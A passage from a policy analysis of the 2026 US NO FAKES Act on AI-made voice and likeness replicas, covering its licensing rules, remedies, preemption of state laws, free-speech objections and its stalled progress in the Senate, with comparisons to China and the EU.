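For other copies, Americans still depend on state law. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right, and its sponsors introduced the latest version on 20 May 2026, the fourth in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026), a substitute text offered by Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn, would give everyone the right to authorise highly realistic, computer-made copies of their voice or appearance.

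The text combines a property right with limits of the kind that personality rights impose:

- The holder could license the right but not sell it while alive, and creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy.
- A licence for an adult would last at most ten years. It would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the uses, unless a union agreement covered replicas.
- After death the heirs could sell the right. It would last ten years, and longer if they kept using it, up to 70 years.
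- A label saying that AI made the copy would be no defence.

The ban on sale would settle much of the argument about the singer who signs everything away at twenty-two, but a company could keep using a copy it made under a licence after the licence ended. The labelling rule is also stricter than the one in the Danish draft.

Someone like the cloned teacher would gain most from the remedies. A person who published the clip would owe at least $5,000 for each work, and the court would have to make a losing defendant pay the teacher's legal fees. Tennessee law gives most people neither of these remedies. The teacher could also have a court clerk issue a subpoena ordering a platform to identify who posted the clip, without first filing a lawsuit.

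Toolmakers would face much less liability. A company would be liable only if its product was mainly designed for copying specifically identified people without permission, had little other commercial purpose, or was advertised for that use. The text covers products that copy "1 or more" such people, so a company offering a library of 200 singers could still be liable. A company offering a general voice app with a tick box would not be.

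### What would happen to state laws

*Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the bill as overriding future state laws on digital replicas. The committee text is narrower. It would override only state claims over replicas in "an expressive work", such as a film or song, and it lists several exceptions.

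| State law | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, including its clause on tools | Survives, because it existed on 2 January 2025 |
| Illinois's rule on digital replicas | Survives, because it took effect one day before that date |
| California's AB 1836 on dead performers | Survives for the same reason |
| New York's December 2025 change on dead performers | At risk where the replica appears in a film or song |
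| State laws on sexual or election deepfakes | Survive, whenever a state passes them |

The bill would therefore prevent much of the growth in the patchwork of state laws but leave existing laws in place. A film studio would have to obey the federal law as well as Tennessee's and California's. The technology industry group NetChoice complains that the bill fails to deliver the uniform standard its sponsors promised, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The bill's text supports this complaint.

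### Protection or censorship?

Supporters argue that state laws leave too many people without help, and that a person should not need a lawsuit to get a fake removed. Coons called the right to one's voice and likeness a matter of "what's most personal to us". Support for the bill extends well beyond Hollywood. Roll Call reports that TikTok and YouTube back it, and that more than 16,000 people signed an open letter from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026), from the record industry group RIAA, says the White House's proposed framework for federal AI law supports it too.

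The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants Congress to reject the bill. In EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026), Katharine Trendacosta argues that the bill would add "another layer of internet censorship" to existing takedown systems and cover speech that the First Amendment protects. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that some of the politicians backing the bill praise it as a way to remove misinformation that embarrasses them.

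The EFF's case partly overstates what the bill covers. Trendacosta describes a property right in a person's "general style", but the committee text covers only highly realistic copies that people would readily identify as someone's voice or appearance. It also excludes news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, unless the copy is sexually explicit.

The objection is much stronger when applied to procedure. Suppose a comedian posts a parody in a senator's cloned voice and the senator's staff send a notice. The platform can remove the video at no legal risk, or keep it up and risk owing at least $25,000 if a court decides it was not parody. A platform that has not tried in good faith to follow the rules could owe up to $750,000 for one work. The text lowers the penalty for a platform that reasonably believed a clip was not a replica, but not for one that reasonably believed it was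 satire.

The comedian could send a counter-notice, which earlier versions did not allow. It would need a signature witnessed by a notary, and the senator would receive a copy with the comedian's name and address. If the senator did not sue, the platform could restore the video after at least 14 days, but it would not have to. Two weeks is a long time in an election campaign, and an anonymous satirist would probably give up.

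To address abusive notices, the sponsors would require anyone who knowingly misrepresents a clip in a notice, or fails to consider in good faith whether it is parody, to pay the poster at least $25,000. That should deter some senders, but it helps only posters who are willing to go to court. Congress could meet more of the EFF's objection by dropping the notary requirement and protecting platforms that reasonably judge a clip to be satire. The EFF also opposed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which has no counter-notice, but its objection is weaker there because few lawful jokes depend on an intimate image of a real person.

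These doubts have delayed the bill. The committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June, though several senators of both parties raised concerns about speech. On 30 September Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz asked whether AI images of the kind President Trump shares, or satire from The Onion, might break the law. Coons replied that the bill was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

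On 21 November Bryan Lourd, head of the talent agency CAA, was still urging Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). Neither chamber appears to have passed it by early December. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The wider fight over state AI laws

In 2025 Cruz tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, with states that did so anyway losing federal money. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, called the plan "federal overreach". Blackburn briefly agreed to a five-year version that exempted likeness laws, then decided it protected creators too little. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan. That September, Cruz said the idea was "not at all dead", according to Biometric Update's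 *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*.

President Trump took another route in December 2025 with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state statute by order, so the ELVIS Act still applies. The act would also be an awkward target because it never mentions AI and covers human impersonators too.

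In June 2026 Blackburn was negotiating a package with the White House that would override some state laws on AI and child safety and include the NO FAKES Act. Raw Story reports that Cruz told Trump over the summer that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate. Almost nobody in the dispute opposes protecting faces and voices, but Blackburn wants that protection in exchange for overriding state laws, so a disagreement about chatbots or children's apps can delay it.

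### Where the rules already agree

Chinese courts, German courts and several US states now agree that a company generally needs permission to publish a commercial copy of a recognisable person. They reach this conclusion from different starting points, and they differ on how to treat jokes and private harassment and on how many people must recognise the voice.

China, the EU and the US also agree, though less fully, that a company should act when it learns of an unlawful copy. In China, that duty can apply to the company that generated the copy. The EU's Digital Services Act applies it to platforms that host the copy. US federal law sets a deadline for acting only on intimate images, and the NO FAKES Act would extend the duty to other replicas.

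Intimate images are the clearest case. The EU bans the tools, the United States punishes people who publish the images, and China can prosecute companies that profit from obscene content. A developer that refuses to make sexual images of real people anywhere gives up little lawful business, apart from services for consenting adults.

The systems differ much more on labels than on consent. China and the EU require labels, while the United States has no general federal duty to label. They also differ on whether users should be traceable, so a voice company could use the same consent check in Shanghai, Berlin and Nashville but would need a different sign-up page in Shanghai.
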